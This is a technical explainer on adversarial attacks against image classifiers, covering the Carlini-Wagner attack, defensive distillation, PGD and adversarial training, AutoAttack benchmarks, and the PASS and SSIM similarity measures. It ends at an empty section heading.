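Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their ImageNet network was Inception v3, a Google model that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. They compared their attack with FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM that takes many small steps, and two other methods. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes more and more pixels, two at a time, until the label changes. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. DeepFool is untargeted, so it is only fair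 to compare it with their attack on the easiest wrong class. The other rows use random targets. The figures are average norms, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l0 (pixels) | Carlini-Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| l0 (pixels) | JSMA, better version | 45 | 58 | too slow to run |
| l2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
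| l2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| l∞ | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| l∞ | Iterated FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| l∞ | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image, for every norm and choice of target. The averages for FGSM cover only its successes, which makes it look better than it was. The gains were largest for l0 and l2. For l∞, the iterated version of FGSM was almost as good, and for the easiest target on CIFAR-10 its average change was smaller, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks were never worse.

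Carlini and Wagner also wrote that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is a change of 0.004. Their average change was that small only for the easiest wrong class. It was 0.006 for a random class and 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps, for the least likely one, which are still very small changes. The l2 and l∞ attacks usually took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, but never more than a few minutes per image.

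### Defensive distillation

The attack became well known largely because it defeated defensive distillation, one of the most promising defences of the time. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted distillation, which normally transfers what a large network has learned to a smaller one, by using two networks of the same size. Training uses a softmax that first divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, to make the probabilities more even.

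The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, often 100, and records the probabilities it outputs for each training image. For a handwritten 7, these might be 80% for "7" and 20% for "1". The defender then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce these probabilities instead of the plain labels, and runs it at a temperature of 1 after training.

Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to be smoother, so that small changes to the input would have little effect on its output. Their measurements seemed to confirm this. The success rate of their attack, JSMA, fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and some gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰.

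The change in temperature shrank the gradients. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives nearly all the probability to one class when the logits are that large. If the logits for cat, dog and ostrich were 200, 100 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of "ostrich" would be about 10⁻⁸⁷. A 32-bit number cannot hold a value that small, so it is rounded to zero and the gradient vanishes.

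Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which one is largest, so it does not move the boundaries between classes. The adversarial examples still existed, but attacks that relied on the softmax output no longer had the gradients they needed to find them. When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again and made two smaller changes to JSMA, the attack fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of digits, altering about 36 pixels on average. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, counts defensive distillation as a case of gradient masking.

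This account doesn't explain why FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the same division by T, and Carlini and Wagner had no explanation for it.

Carlini and Wagner's own attack worked without modification because its margin loss uses logits and never passes through softmax. It succeeded on every image against distilled networks, in all three norms. The average l2 norm for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation added almost no value, which is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the necessary change nearly doubled. But spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, 0.60 is still less than three brightness steps per value. When they raised the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, JSMA failed more often, but the average distance their own attack found had almost no correlation with temperature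 (−0.05).

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network, with a high κ, and tested them on the distilled one. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, almost all examples transferred at κ = 20, where the first network gives the target class nearly 500 million times the probability of any other class. Transferring almost all examples to a distilled network took κ = 40.

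### What the search assumes about vision

The attack measures visibility only through the norm. If two perturbations fool the network, the one with the smaller norm counts as better, even if a person would notice it first. The attack also sets no upper limit on the norm. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as a success however large the change was, so their 100% success rate can't be used to judge visibility without the average norms.

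Carlini and Wagner judged visibility by looking at the images themselves, without a study of other viewers. For each norm, they showed one digit from each class with attacks targeting each of the nine other classes. They found almost all of the l2 attack images indistinguishable from the originals. A few of the l∞ changes were noticeable. The l0 changes were also noticeable, because the l0 norm does not limit how much each pixel changes. A change could therefore be the smallest the search could find under its norm and still be visible.

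Photographs are an easier test of the assumption. The l2 change for a random target on ImageNet averaged 0.96, or about half a brightness step per value when spread over 268,203 values. A change that small would be invisible by almost any reasonable measure. On MNIST, the corresponding figure is about 16 brightness steps, so the choice of measure matters more.

However, any measure of difference with a usable gradient can replace ‖δ‖₂² in the penalty form. Xiang and colleagues applied the same form to the coordinates of point clouds, and a later attack, GeoA3, added measures of surface shape to it.

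### Its standing among newer attacks

Newer methods find equally small or smaller changes with far fewer steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest change any attack found. The l2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack did not make the top five on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and the l∞ version was among the five worst on CIFAR-10.

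The original Carlini-Wagner code takes up to 90,000 steps, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the attack considerably to fit the limit of 2,000 passes. Its score also depended heavily on the implementation. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, three software libraries' versions of the l2 attack scored between 95.5 and 96.0, not far below the leading score of 98.9, but two other libraries' versions scored 84.8 and 65.3. A poor result for the Carlini-Wagner attack may therefore reflect the implementation or the time allowed more than the method.

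In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently lead the benchmark. Several of the newer methods save time by dropping the outer search over c. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), for example, tightens its limit on the norm after each success and loosens it after each failure, so it needs one run instead of nine. Most of the leading attacks also rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length.

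By 2026, researchers could leave the Carlini-Wagner attack out of a serious evaluation. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended networks with seven minimum-norm methods and did not include it. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tables of data, still calls it state of the art, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) presents it as the stronger but slower alternative to FGSM. The second description is accurate, but FGSM is easy to beat. The attack's margin loss has stayed in use more than its search method, and Cinà and colleagues list it among the three losses that most current attacks use.

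## Projected gradient descent within a fixed limit

Like FGSM, projected gradient descent (PGD) tries to raise the loss as much as possible within a limit ε. It takes many smaller steps instead of one and computes a new gradient before each, so it can change direction where the loss surface curves. When a step leaves the allowed set, PGD moves the perturbation back to the nearest allowed point, which is called projection. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose PGD because it was already the standard method for large optimisation problems with constraints.

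### The algorithm

For an image x with correct label y, the attacker chooses the budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Take a step that raises the loss. For an l∞ limit, this means adding α · sign(g) to δ.
4. Project δ back onto the allowed set, and clip any pixel of x + δ that is below 0 or above 1.
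5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps.

Gradient descent normally lowers a function, so PGD raises the loss by running gradient descent on the negative of the loss. The random start lets the attacker repeat the attack from different points and keep the best result.

The projection depends on the norm. For an l∞ limit, it clips each entry separately:

δᵢ ← ε if δᵢ > ε, and δᵢ ← −ε if δᵢ < −ε.

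For an l2 limit, it shortens the whole perturbation without changing its direction:

δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ > ε.

The step in line 3 usually changes too, to the gradient scaled to length α.

Here are two steps on three pixels, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06. The gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 0.6) at the first step and (0.3, 0.6, 0.6) at the second. For simplicity, both columns use the same gradients. On a real network, the second gradient would differ between the columns because their first steps end at different points.

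| Stage | l∞ limit | l2 limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random start | (0.02, −0.05, 0.07) | (0.02, −0.05, 0.07) |
| After step 1 | (0.08, −0.11, 0.13) | (0.06, −0.07, 0.11) |
| After projection | (0.08, −0.10, 0.10) | (0.042, −0.049, 0.077) |
| After step 2 | (0.14, −0.04, 0.16) | (0.062, −0.009, 0.117) |
| After projection | (0.10, −0.04, 0.10) | (0.047, −0.007, 0.088) |

Clipping affects only the entries that are too large, so the first pixel keeps its change of 0.08 after step 1, whereas rescaling shrinks all three entries. The second pixel's gradient entry changes sign between the steps, so PGD first darkens that pixel and then brightens it. FGSM uses only one gradient and would have left the pixel at one of its limits.

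The step size and the number of steps together determine how much a pixel's value can change. Moving from −ε to ε, the full width of the allowed range, requires a change of 2ε. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses steps of ε/10, so its 20 steps are just enough to move a pixel from one end of the range to the other.

### Training on the attack's output

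Mądry and colleagues wanted a network that resists every perturbation within the budget, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. They wrote this goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over all images of [ the maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker seeks the inner maximum, and the defender the outer minimum. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it. PGD finds a perturbation with a high loss, but not necessarily the highest, so a network that resists PGD may still misclassify the image under another allowed perturbation.

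To train a network with PGD, the defender runs the attack on the current network for each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs new perturbations because the network has changed. FGSM training uses the same formula but replaces the inner maximum with a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues found this adequate for small perturbation limits. With large limits, the network overfitted to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

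This procedure does not obviously lower the inner maximum, because changing the weights can also change which perturbation is worst. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem implies that the defender can compute the gradient for the weights at the worst perturbation, as if that perturbation were fixed, and that a small step against this gradient will lower the maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks with ReLUs are not smooth and PGD only approximates the worst perturbation. In the experiments, the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

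The network also has to be large enough to learn from PGD images. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify unperturbed images. The researchers explain that a boundary that keeps a whole box of perturbed images on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that separates only the original images. For CIFAR-10, they made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

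### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and trained against attacks of 40 steps of size 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they set ε to 8/255, or eight brightness levels, and trained against attacks of 7 steps of size 2/255. They did not test whether people can see a change of that size. The table gives the accuracy of the two trained networks, with the number of attack steps in brackets.

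| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% (40) | 50.0% (7) |
| PGD, more steps | 91.8% (100) | 45.8% (20) |
| PGD, 20 restarts | 89.3% (100) | – |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss | 94.0% (40) | 46.8% (30) |

Without adversarial training, the MNIST network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% of digits perturbed with FGSM. Adversarial training therefore made it much more accurate on perturbed digits and barely reduced its accuracy on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network still misclassified more than half of the perturbed images, and its clean accuracy was about eight percentage points below the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

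The resistance also depended on the budget used in training. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once ε was slightly above 0.3.

### Do restarts find anything worse?

The loss has many local maxima within the limit, and PGD stops at whichever one it reaches. If some were much higher than others, a single run would be a poor estimate of the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

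The runs found different perturbations. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. On the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped but stayed well above that of a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction in which the linear approximation behind FGSM predicts that the loss will fall.

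Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this evidence that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. They could not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss, but they thought gradient methods were unlikely to find them.

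Restarts still made some difference on MNIST, where twenty runs of 40 steps reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, probably because one slightly better run can push an image across a nearby class boundary. Some starting points were also too far away, since forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4 and the allowed range is 0.6 wide.

A more serious limitation is that all 100,000 runs used the same loss and the same kind of step. If a network's gradients are useless, every run will fail in the same way, and the final losses will again be close together. Agreement between restarts is therefore good evidence only if the gradients are reliable.

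### Gradient masking

Gradient masking keeps PGD from finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. On a defensively distilled network, for example, the gradient rounds to zero, so line 3 of the algorithm adds nothing. Even with more steps and restarts, the perturbation stays at its random start, so the test measures accuracy under random noise, which is usually close to clean accuracy.

Less extreme cases are harder to spot. A gradient may be large but point in a useless direction, as it does after catastrophic overfitting, or a layer may round its values and so have no slope. A PGD test can also be too weak even when there is no masking. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) attributes this to the fixed step size and the reliance on a single loss. In its evaluations, attacks were also significantly stronger when computed with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

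Two simple checks can reveal a weak test. The first is whether accuracy stays high when ε is above 0.5, since an attacker can then turn every pixel mid-grey and leave the classifier no information about the image. Mądry and colleagues pointed to an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% against FGSM at ε = 0.7, so the attack must have missed this obvious solution. The second check is to attack the network with examples made for a different network. If these succeed more often than white-box PGD, the network's own gradients are probably misleading. The CIFAR-10 network from 2017 passed this check, with an accuracy of 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 64.2% on examples made for a separately trained copy.

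Many early defences failed such scrutiny. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how stronger attacks got past defences that relied on gradient masking, and how this led to standard test suites. Carlini and others published a checklist in 2019. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, evaluators should use several different attacks, confirm that each has converged, and adapt attacks to the defence.

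AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, put part of this advice into software with fixed settings, so that a defender cannot choose a weak configuration. It combines four attacks, and the network has to classify an image correctly under all of them:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is an untargeted PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- **Auto-PGD with the DLR loss** is targeted. The loss divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change it. This defeats the effect that protected distilled networks.
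- **FAB** looks for the smallest successful change, like the Carlini-Wagner attack.
- **Square Attack** tries random square patches and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so there is nothing to mask.

How much AutoAttack lowers accuracy compared with PGD depends on the network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Switching from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 46.5% to 42.2%, but that of a larger network, Swin-L, only from 63.9% to 62.3%. The gap can be wider for networks trained with single-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for one such CIFAR-10 network.

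RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, uses AutoAttack for its main scores. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2% on its CIFAR-10 list, where an undefended network scores zero. The 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, less than two points below their own 20-step PGD result, so their conjecture has held up well for that network.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. For example, one network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack with MeanSparse, an add-on for trained networks that suppresses small variations in their internal features. That would have been the top score, but accuracy fell to 73.10% when evaluators used BPDA, which replaces a layer that is hard to differentiate with a smoother approximation when computing the gradient. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100,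 a similar dataset with 100 classes, another MeanSparse network fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. The largest corrections on the CIFAR-10 list are for a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, and one based on differential equations, which fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

### The best robust accuracy so far

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at ε = 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It was trained on the standard 50,000 images and 300 million synthetic ones. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported higher scores for a network outside the leaderboard, with 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. That network is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, and it was trained mostly on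 synthetic images. The best robust accuracy has risen by about 31 points since 2017, but a quarter of the test images remain vulnerable to a change of eight brightness steps.

The usual ImageNet budget is half as large, 4/255, so its results are not directly comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the best leaderboard result as 62.12%, with 78.80% on clean images. That network also uses MeanSparse, and the 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be slightly too high. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network outside the leaderboard, trained on a collection of more than a billion web images.

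Training at that scale was feasible only because Wang and colleagues simplified the attack. They trained mainly on small images with two PGD steps per image and used full-size images with three steps only in a short final stage. They estimated that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have required about 20 times as much computation.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust networks with normally trained networks of the same or similar design and found an average gap in clean accuracy of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

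High robust accuracy does not mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet networks labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people about half the time on the pictures made using it. This result is partly built into the test, because exactly one of the two networks matches each person's choice, so the average has to be 50%. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

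### FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and PGD compared

The name "Carlini-Wagner" can be misleading in tables of robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues used it for PGD with the margin loss and a fixed limit, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* also lists a 30-step version with an l∞ limit. The comparison below uses the original Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change, and the norms that *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, assigns to each attack.

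| | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it fixes | The budget ε | The target class and the lead κ it should have | The budget ε, the step size and the number of steps |
| What it optimises | Maximises a linear approximation of the loss | Minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for missing the target | Maximises the loss itself, within the budget |
| Gradient computations per image | 1 | Up to 90,000 in the original code | One per step, often 7 to 100, multiplied by the number of restarts |
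| Usual norm | l∞ | l2 | l∞ |

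## PASS, a similarity score modelled on how people compare images

FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD all measure the size of a change with an lp-norm, which compares two images one pixel at a time. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) proposed the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS), which is closer to the way a person compares images. PASS first lines up the changed image with the original, then compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

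### Small shifts with large norms

Suppose a picture of 100 × 100 pixels is dark grey (0.2) on the left half and light grey (0.8) on the right. Moving the edge one pixel to the right changes 100 pixels by 0.6 each, which gives an l2 norm of 6 and an l∞ norm of 0.6. If the edge stays in place and every pixel is made lighter or darker by 0.05 at random, the l2 norm is 5 and the l∞ norm is 0.05. The speckled picture is therefore closer to the original by both norms, although the speckle is easy to see on plain grey and few people would notice that the edge had moved.

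Rozsa and colleagues argued that "imperceptible" should cover small shifts and rotations, even noticeable ones, as long as the result is a plausible view of the same thing. In their example of face verification, a human operator accepts a face seen from a slightly different angle but would probably notice a stretched or very noisy picture, even if the person were still recognisable. This meaning is closer to "non-suspicious" than to "indistinguishable". PASS still needs the original image for comparison, though, and the operator may never see it.

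### Aligning the images

The first stage looks for the homography that best fits the changed image onto the original. A homography is a transform of a flat picture, described by a 3 × 3 matrix. It moves the point (u, v) to

u′ = (p₁u + p₂v + p₃) / (p₇u + p₈v + 1)

v′ = (p₄u + p₅v + p₆) / (p₇u + p₈v + 1).

The ninth entry of the matrix is the 1 in the denominators. The entries p₃ and p₆ shift the picture, while p₁, p₂, p₄ and p₅ rotate, stretch or slant it. The entries p₇ and p₈ add perspective, which makes parallel lines converge, as the edges of a poster do when it is photographed from one side. For a shift of two pixels to the right, p₁ and p₅ are 1, p₃ is 2 and the other five parameters are 0.

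PASS measures how well the images align with the enhanced correlation coefficient (ECC), which *Projective Image Alignment by Using ECC Maximization* (Evangelidis and Psarakis, 2008) applied to homographies. The calculation subtracts each image's mean brightness from its pixels and scales the results so their squares add up to 1. It then multiplies the corresponding values from the two images and adds up the products. The pixels (50, 100, 150) and the brighter pixels (70, 120, 170) both become (−0.71, 0, 0.71), so their ECC is 1. A uniform change in brightness or contrast therefore doesn't affect the alignment.

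The search for the best homography starts from a guess, computes a small correction that should raise the ECC, and repeats this until the corrections become tiny. *Adversarial Robustness* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017), a later paper that uses PASS, limits the search to 100 rounds. Evangelidis and Psarakis warn that the search can settle on a wrong alignment when the two images overlap only a little. This is unlikely with the standard attacks because they do not shift the image.

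### Comparing the windows with SSIM

The second stage computes the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed to predict how good a distorted image looks to people. SSIM compares the two images in a window of 11 × 11 pixels, with the most weight at the centre (the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels). If μ and μ′ are the mean brightness of the window in the original and the changed image, σ and σ′ the standard deviations, and cov the covariance between the two, the three terms are:

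luminance = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

structure = (cov + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃).

The constants stop the fractions from becoming unstable when a window is nearly black or nearly flat. With brightness from 0 to 255, they are about 6.5, 58.5 and 29.3. The window's score is the product of the three terms. The window then moves by one pixel, and the SSIM of the whole image is the average score over all positions.

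For a small example, take a patch of four pixels with equal weights and brightness values of 100, 120, 100 and 120. Its mean is 110 and its variance is 133.3 (the sum of squared differences from the mean, 400, divided by one less than the number of pixels). An attack changes the patch to 110, 110, 90 and 130. The mean is still 110, so the luminance term is 1. The variance has doubled to 266.7, the product of the standard deviations is 188.6, and the covariance is 133.3. The other terms are

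contrast = (377.1 + 58.5) / (133.3 + 266.7 + 58.5) = 0.95

structure = (133.3 + 29.3) / (188.6 + 29.3) = 0.75,

and the SSIM is 0.71. The table compares this with two other changes to the same patch. All three change every pixel by 10 steps, so they have the same l0, l2 and l∞ norms.

| Changed patch | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110, 130, 110, 130 (brighter) | 0.996 | 1 | 1 | 0.996 |
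| 110, 110, 90, 130 (pattern altered) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 110, 110, 110, 110 (pattern erased) | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |

The structure term in the last row is 1 only because a flat patch has no variation to correlate, which reduces the term to C₃/C₃. The whole penalty comes from the contrast term.

Wang and colleagues showed how far SSIM and the l2 norm can diverge on a real photograph. They added noise to a picture of a boat, which gave an SSIM of 0.30, and then followed the gradient of SSIM up and down while holding the l2 norm of the change fixed. The highest score they reached was 0.93, for a picture that kept the local patterns of the original. The lowest was −0.54, for one in which some of the patterns had reversed from light to dark. (SSIM becomes negative when the covariance is sufficiently negative.)

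PASS is the SSIM between the original image and the aligned image. Alignment comes first because SSIM compares windows at the same position, so even a slight shift can sharply lower the score where there is fine detail. In the grey picture above, alignment would almost completely undo the shift of the edge but would not remove the speckle.

### The sign step and the raw gradient

Rozsa and colleagues used PASS to compare FGSM with their variant, the fast gradient value method (FGV). FGV moves along the raw gradient instead of its sign, so apart from scaling it is the l2 step derived earlier. For each method, they searched along its direction for the smallest step that changed the label.

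On MNIST, the FGSM images had noticeably lower l∞ norms than the FGV images but much lower PASS scores. The table gives both values for two of the paper's examples, a digit and a photograph of a goldfish, with the l∞ norm in brightness steps.

| Image and network | Method | PASS | l2 norm per pixel | l∞ norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit 9, LeNet | FGSM | 0.727 | 0.990 | 13 |
| Digit 9, LeNet | FGV | 0.979 | 0.196 | 22 |
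| Goldfish, GoogLeNet | FGSM | 0.341 | 0.162 | 21 |
| Goldfish, GoogLeNet | FGV | 0.663 | 0.089 | 120 |
| Goldfish, ResNet-152 | FGSM | 0.917 | 0.031 | 4 |
| Goldfish, ResNet-152 | FGV | 0.983 | 0.012 | 17 |

FGSM does badly because it changes the plain background as much as the object, and the SSIM formula penalises noise most where the original is flat. For noise of 13 steps up and down on a flat grey patch, the contrast term is 58.5 / (169 + 58.5), or 0.26. On a patch with a standard deviation of 60 steps, the same noise leaves an SSIM of about 0.98 if it is unrelated to the pattern underneath. This matches human vision, where strong texture is known to hide small changes.

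Rozsa and colleagues concluded that neither the l2 nor the l∞ norm maps well to PASS. Their illustrations support this only for l∞. In all three pairs, the image with the higher PASS also has the lower l2 norm. The paper also gives scores for six more images, made with its own targeted method. With these included, the l2 norm ranks the four digits and the eight goldfish in the same order as PASS. This agreement is not very surprising, because none of these methods tries to shift or rotate the picture, and those are the changes on which PASS and the l2 norm should disagree most.

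### A threshold for visibility

Rozsa and colleagues wanted the definition of an adversarial image to exclude visible changes, so they added a minimum score τ between 0 and 1. For an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, the adversarial image is the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′), provided that f(x′) ≠ y and PASS(x′, x) ≥ τ.

The dissimilarity d can be an lp-norm or 1 − PASS. If an altered image fools the network but has a PASS score below τ, the attack has failed. Rozsa and colleagues rejected both GoogLeNet goldfish images in the table for this reason, although the network classified one as a starfish and the other as a loggerhead turtle. They accepted both ResNet-152 goldfish images.

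Using the formula requires choosing τ, which Rozsa and colleagues say may vary with the network and the dataset. They don't give a general value or a procedure for finding one. They present the FGSM digit as adversarial with a PASS score of 0.727 and reject a goldfish with a score of 0.663. When they selected altered ImageNet photographs for training, they kept only those scoring above 0.99, about 250,000 out of 300,000.

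A stricter PASS threshold did not always improve training. On MNIST, Rozsa and colleagues sorted altered digits by PASS and trained networks on each group. Networks trained on digits that scored from 0.8 to 0.9 misclassified 0.82% of ordinary test digits and 8.1% of a mixed set of adversarial ones. Networks trained on digits that scored above 0.9 misclassified 1.14% and 13.9%, respectively. The most similar images were probably too close to the originals for the networks to learn much from them.

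Attackers can also build a similarity limit into the attack. *DASH* (2025), which combines existing attacks, limits its perturbations with SSIM instead of an lp-norm.

### Borrowed evidence about viewers

Rozsa and colleagues describe PASS as more consistent with human perception than lp-norms, but they did not show their images to any viewers. Their evidence about people came from earlier research into SSIM, most of which concerned image compression.

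Wang and colleagues collected ratings for 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs. SSIM had a correlation of 0.967 with the ratings. The older measure, PSNR, which is a rescaled form of the average squared error and so of the l2 norm, did less well but was still useful, with a correlation of 0.905. Flynn, Ward and colleagues (2013), in *Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm*, asked 30 people whether pairs of greyscale pictures were identical or different. The SSIM at which at least half of the participants could no longer tell a compressed picture from its original was 0.96 for four of the six pictures and 0.92 for the other two.

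These results are a weak basis for choosing τ, because JPEG compression blurs detail and produces visible blocks, while FGSM adds something more like fine noise. A threshold of 0.95 would also exclude the ResNet-152 goldfish at 0.917, which Rozsa and colleagues accepted. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 for changes of up to 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and 0.47 for changes of up to 32/255. It more cautiously treats these figures as measured distortion and does not call any of the changes imperceptible.

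Three years after PASS, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) compared similarity measures directly with human ratings in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They applied six attacks, including FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and PGD, at five strengths each to 12 ImageNet photographs. Eighteen people saw each of the 360 results beside its original and rated the damage from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The average ratings had a correlation of 0.936 with SSIM and 0.977 with a measure called MAD (most apparent distortion). Fezza and colleagues consider lp-norms unsuitable for judging how similar an adversarial image looks to its original.

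This is good evidence for the second stage of PASS, but Fezza and colleagues did not include the alignment stage. They also used attacks that ranged from invisible to severe, and a measure can correlate well over that range and still be inaccurate near the point where changes first become visible. Automatic measures do much worse on attacks with no norm limit. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared a range of them with human ratings of such images, and even the most consistent, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3.

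### What PASS takes for granted

SSIM needs a pixel grid because it compares each window in the original image with the window at the same position in the changed image, and both windows must have the same number of pixels in the same arrangement. It also needs a brightness value at every position. Rozsa, Günther and Boult convert colour images to greyscale before computing PASS, so changing red to a green with the same grey value would leave the score at 1, even if the change were obvious to a viewer.

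The alignment stage assumes that the subject is flat. A homography can correct the view of a poster, but when a person turns their head, the nose moves further across the image than the ears, and no single homography can undo that. PASS therefore only partly covers the change of viewpoint in the face-verification example. A homography can undo a stretch, however, and PASS does not penalise the size of the correction, so the stretched face that an operator would notice could score close to 1. In principle, a 6 turned upside down into a 9 could also score close to 1, so a high PASS does not guarantee that two images show the same thing.

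PASS has no direct 3D equivalent because a point cloud has no pixel grid, usually has no brightness values, and has a shape that is not flat.

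## Whether people see images with a small norm difference as alike

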